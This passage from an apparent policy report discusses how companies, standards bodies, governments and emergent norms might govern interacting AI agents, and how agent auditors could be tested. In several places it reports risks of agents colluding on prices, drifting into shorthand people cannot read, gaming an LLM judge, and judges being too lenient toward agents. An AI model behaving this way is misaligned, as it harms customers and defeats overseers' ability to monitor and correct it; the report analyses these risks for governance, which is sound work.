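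For the open environment, Reid and colleagues mostly advise a company to treat every unknown agent as a possible attacker and to limit what its own agents can do. This protects the company but not third parties, such as customers who pay more because sellers' agents match each other's prices.

### Companies and the designers of protocols

AI companies can make rules faster than anyone else, including legislatures, because they can retrain a model, change its instructions or shut it down. When Moltbook's operators rewrote the file that agents read every half hour, daily posts fell by half.

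The main objection is that companies often gain from the behaviour that most needs a rule. Reid and colleagues observe that collusion, unlike most other failures, usually benefits the organisation that deploys the agent. They cite a study of German petrol stations that found margins in markets with two or three stations rose by about 36% after the stations adopted pricing software. The software did not use language models, and the programs had no way to send each other messages. A station owner with higher profits has little reason to look for the cause. An AI company whose customers are sellers also has little reason to look, because its customers benefit from the higher profits.

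Standards bodies and protocol designers can write rules that apply across companies. Once everybody uses a protocol, its rules can work automatically, because an agent that doesn't follow them can't connect. But adoption is voluntary at first, and companies mostly pay for the parts they need to do business.

In *Governance by Design*, Ruan (2026) tried to measure which social functions are missing from the world of OpenClaw and Moltbook. He used the sociologist Talcott Parsons's theory that every lasting society has to obtain resources, pursue common goals, settle conflicts and preserve its values. Ruan divided these needs into 64 functions and found evidence of at most 19% of them. Payment and messaging systems were relatively well developed, but there was almost no active governance. Protocols by dozens of other teams showed the same pattern.

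The exact percentage means little, because the checklist comes from human societies and includes things like kinship, which agents may not need. The pattern is still plausible, since a payment protocol earns money for whoever runs it, while a court for agents mostly costs money and its benefits are spread among everyone who trades.

The US standards institute NIST is trying to fill part of the gap with its AI Agent Standards Initiative. The initiative supports industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). Its early documents are mostly questions. In a February draft paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NIST asked companies how AI agents differ from other software and what information is needed to identify one. In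 October, NIST staff published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in a series on agent identity.

The identity project leaves out the hardest case for now. *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, says the project does not aim to cover outside agents from untrusted sources, although later versions might. The project could therefore help the shop chain keep track of its own agents, but not help it decide whether to trust a stranger's. NIST is also preparing sets of security controls for AI, and IDMWORKS, a consultancy, reports that one of the five sets is for multi-agent systems.

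### What governments have done so far

Unlike companies and standards bodies, governments can impose rules on those who would rather not take part. They can make owners pay for harm, seize assets and require registration. But they act slowly, their laws apply only within their borders, and they often know less about the technology than the companies they regulate. Evans and colleagues, for example, doubt that the US Securities and Exchange Commission could catch colluding AI trading platforms by hiring business-school graduates with spreadsheets.

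The EU AI Act is the main binding law here, and its duties are taking effect in stages. It mostly regulates individual AI systems and the companies that supply or use them. Ruan places it among frameworks that suit agents inside one organisation but not agents that meet across the internet, partly because some of their provisions assume a single jurisdiction or a fixed human principal. The Act can apply to the shop chain's system and to its supplier's, but it doesn't seem to have specific rules for harm that arises only when two lawful systems interact.

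Most other official work is advice. Singapore published a governance framework for agentic AI in January 2026, which Reid and colleagues list as guidance on single agents. Their own report covers dealings between organisations in much more detail, but it makes no policy recommendations and does not commit the Australian government to anything.

| Official work | Covers dealings between different owners' agents? | Binding? |
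|---|---|---|
| Australian report, August 2026 | Yes, in detail | No |
| NIST's identity project | Not with outside agents from untrusted sources | No |
| Singapore's framework, January 2026 | Mainly about single agents | No |
| EU AI Act | Apparently no specific rules | Yes |

Older laws still apply to companies that use agents. Competition law forbids price-fixing whether people or programs carry it out. But it mostly targets agreements, and there may be no agreement when sellers' agents merely watch and match each other's prices. A new law to address this gap seems better than a general code for agent societies, because the harm is familiar and only the evidence has changed.

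Governments could also pass a short law requiring anyone whose agent signs contracts or moves money to register as its owner and to cover the damage if it breaks a deal. Standards bodies could decide what the registration looks like. The main difficulty is that owners could register in whichever country requires the least of them, so the larger markets would have to refuse registrations from countries that don't enforce them.

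### Rules that nobody wrote

Some researchers hope that agents will develop workable norms on their own, as people did long before legislatures existed. Such norms would be especially useful where there is no authority. Reid and colleagues cite experiments in which populations of language models settled on shared conventions without central direction. In AI Village, a long-running project in which several companies' models share an online environment, agents set up a public page where other agents could contact them, and revised its conventions when visitors had trouble.

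But norms that suit the agents may not suit anyone else. Sellers' agents, for example, can quite easily learn the norm "never undercut a rival." The populations that settled on conventions also developed strong collective biases. Agents may drift towards shorthand that is efficient for them but unreadable for people, which would make every other kind of rule harder to enforce.

Norms are also hard to change once newcomers have adapted to them. Reid and colleagues worry that early agents could shape the registries, reputation scores and habits that later agents take for granted. Agents already seem to be building much of what other agents use. Research on tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol found that the share with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later.

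Emergent norms are probably good enough for harmless matters such as how two agents greet each other or format a date. They are a poor choice when they can harm people outside the group, because those people have no part in forming them. The political economist Elinor Ostrom found that human communities that manage lakes and pastures well over the long term have clear membership, monitoring and penalties, not just habits. Researchers have since built software institutions on her principles.

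### Who audits the auditors?

Someone has to check whether agents follow the rules, but people can't read millions of messages a day. Evans and colleagues propose that AI systems belonging to companies and to different branches of government audit one another.

The auditors could share the blind spots of the agents they check, as copies of one model often do. Reid and colleagues warn that a language model acting as judge may also be too agreeable towards the agents it judges. Agents trained to score well with the judge may learn to exploit its weaknesses.

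A regulator can test an auditor without an endless chain of other auditors by planting violations and counting how many the auditor reports. If the regulator plants 100 and the auditor finds 90, the auditor misses about 10% of violations of those kinds. Reid and colleagues recommend a test like this for human overseers, and it should work just as well for machines. It doesn't measure how well the auditor finds kinds of violations that nobody thought to plant, so people would still have to investigate some real cases from scratch.

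The enforcer in the Cournot trial was easier to audit than a language model because it was a fixed program with public thresholds and a permanent log. Anyone with the records could check whether a fine was correct. But when thresholds are public, agents can learn to stay just inside them. It might be sensible to use a language model to look for suspicious behaviour and a simple, public rule to decide on penalties.

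*Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) proposes a stricter check for buildings. Agents for tenants, owners and energy companies would negotiate over heating, and a program that simulates the building would test each command before it reached the equipment. The equipment would never carry out a forbidden command, so enforcement wouldn't depend on the agents caring about fines. Because the simulation can be wrong, Ghoroghi wants it to report its margin of error, give reasons, allow appeals and leave the building in a safe state whenever it refuses a command. Ghoroghi argues that even an imperfect check of this kind is better than having none.

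Payment networks could play a similar role in trade, since they can refuse to move the money. They could block payments from an agent that had no registered owner or had exceeded its spending limit, but they couldn't judge whether a price resulted from collusion.

Ghoroghi also suggests that who can change a rule should depend on who the change would affect. The agents present can agree on changes that affect only the parties they represent, such as letting a room get one degree colder this evening. A rule should be much harder to change if the change could harm people who aren't represented, such as future tenants. By the same reasoning, sellers' agents should have no say over the rules on price-fixing, because their customers would pay the higher prices.
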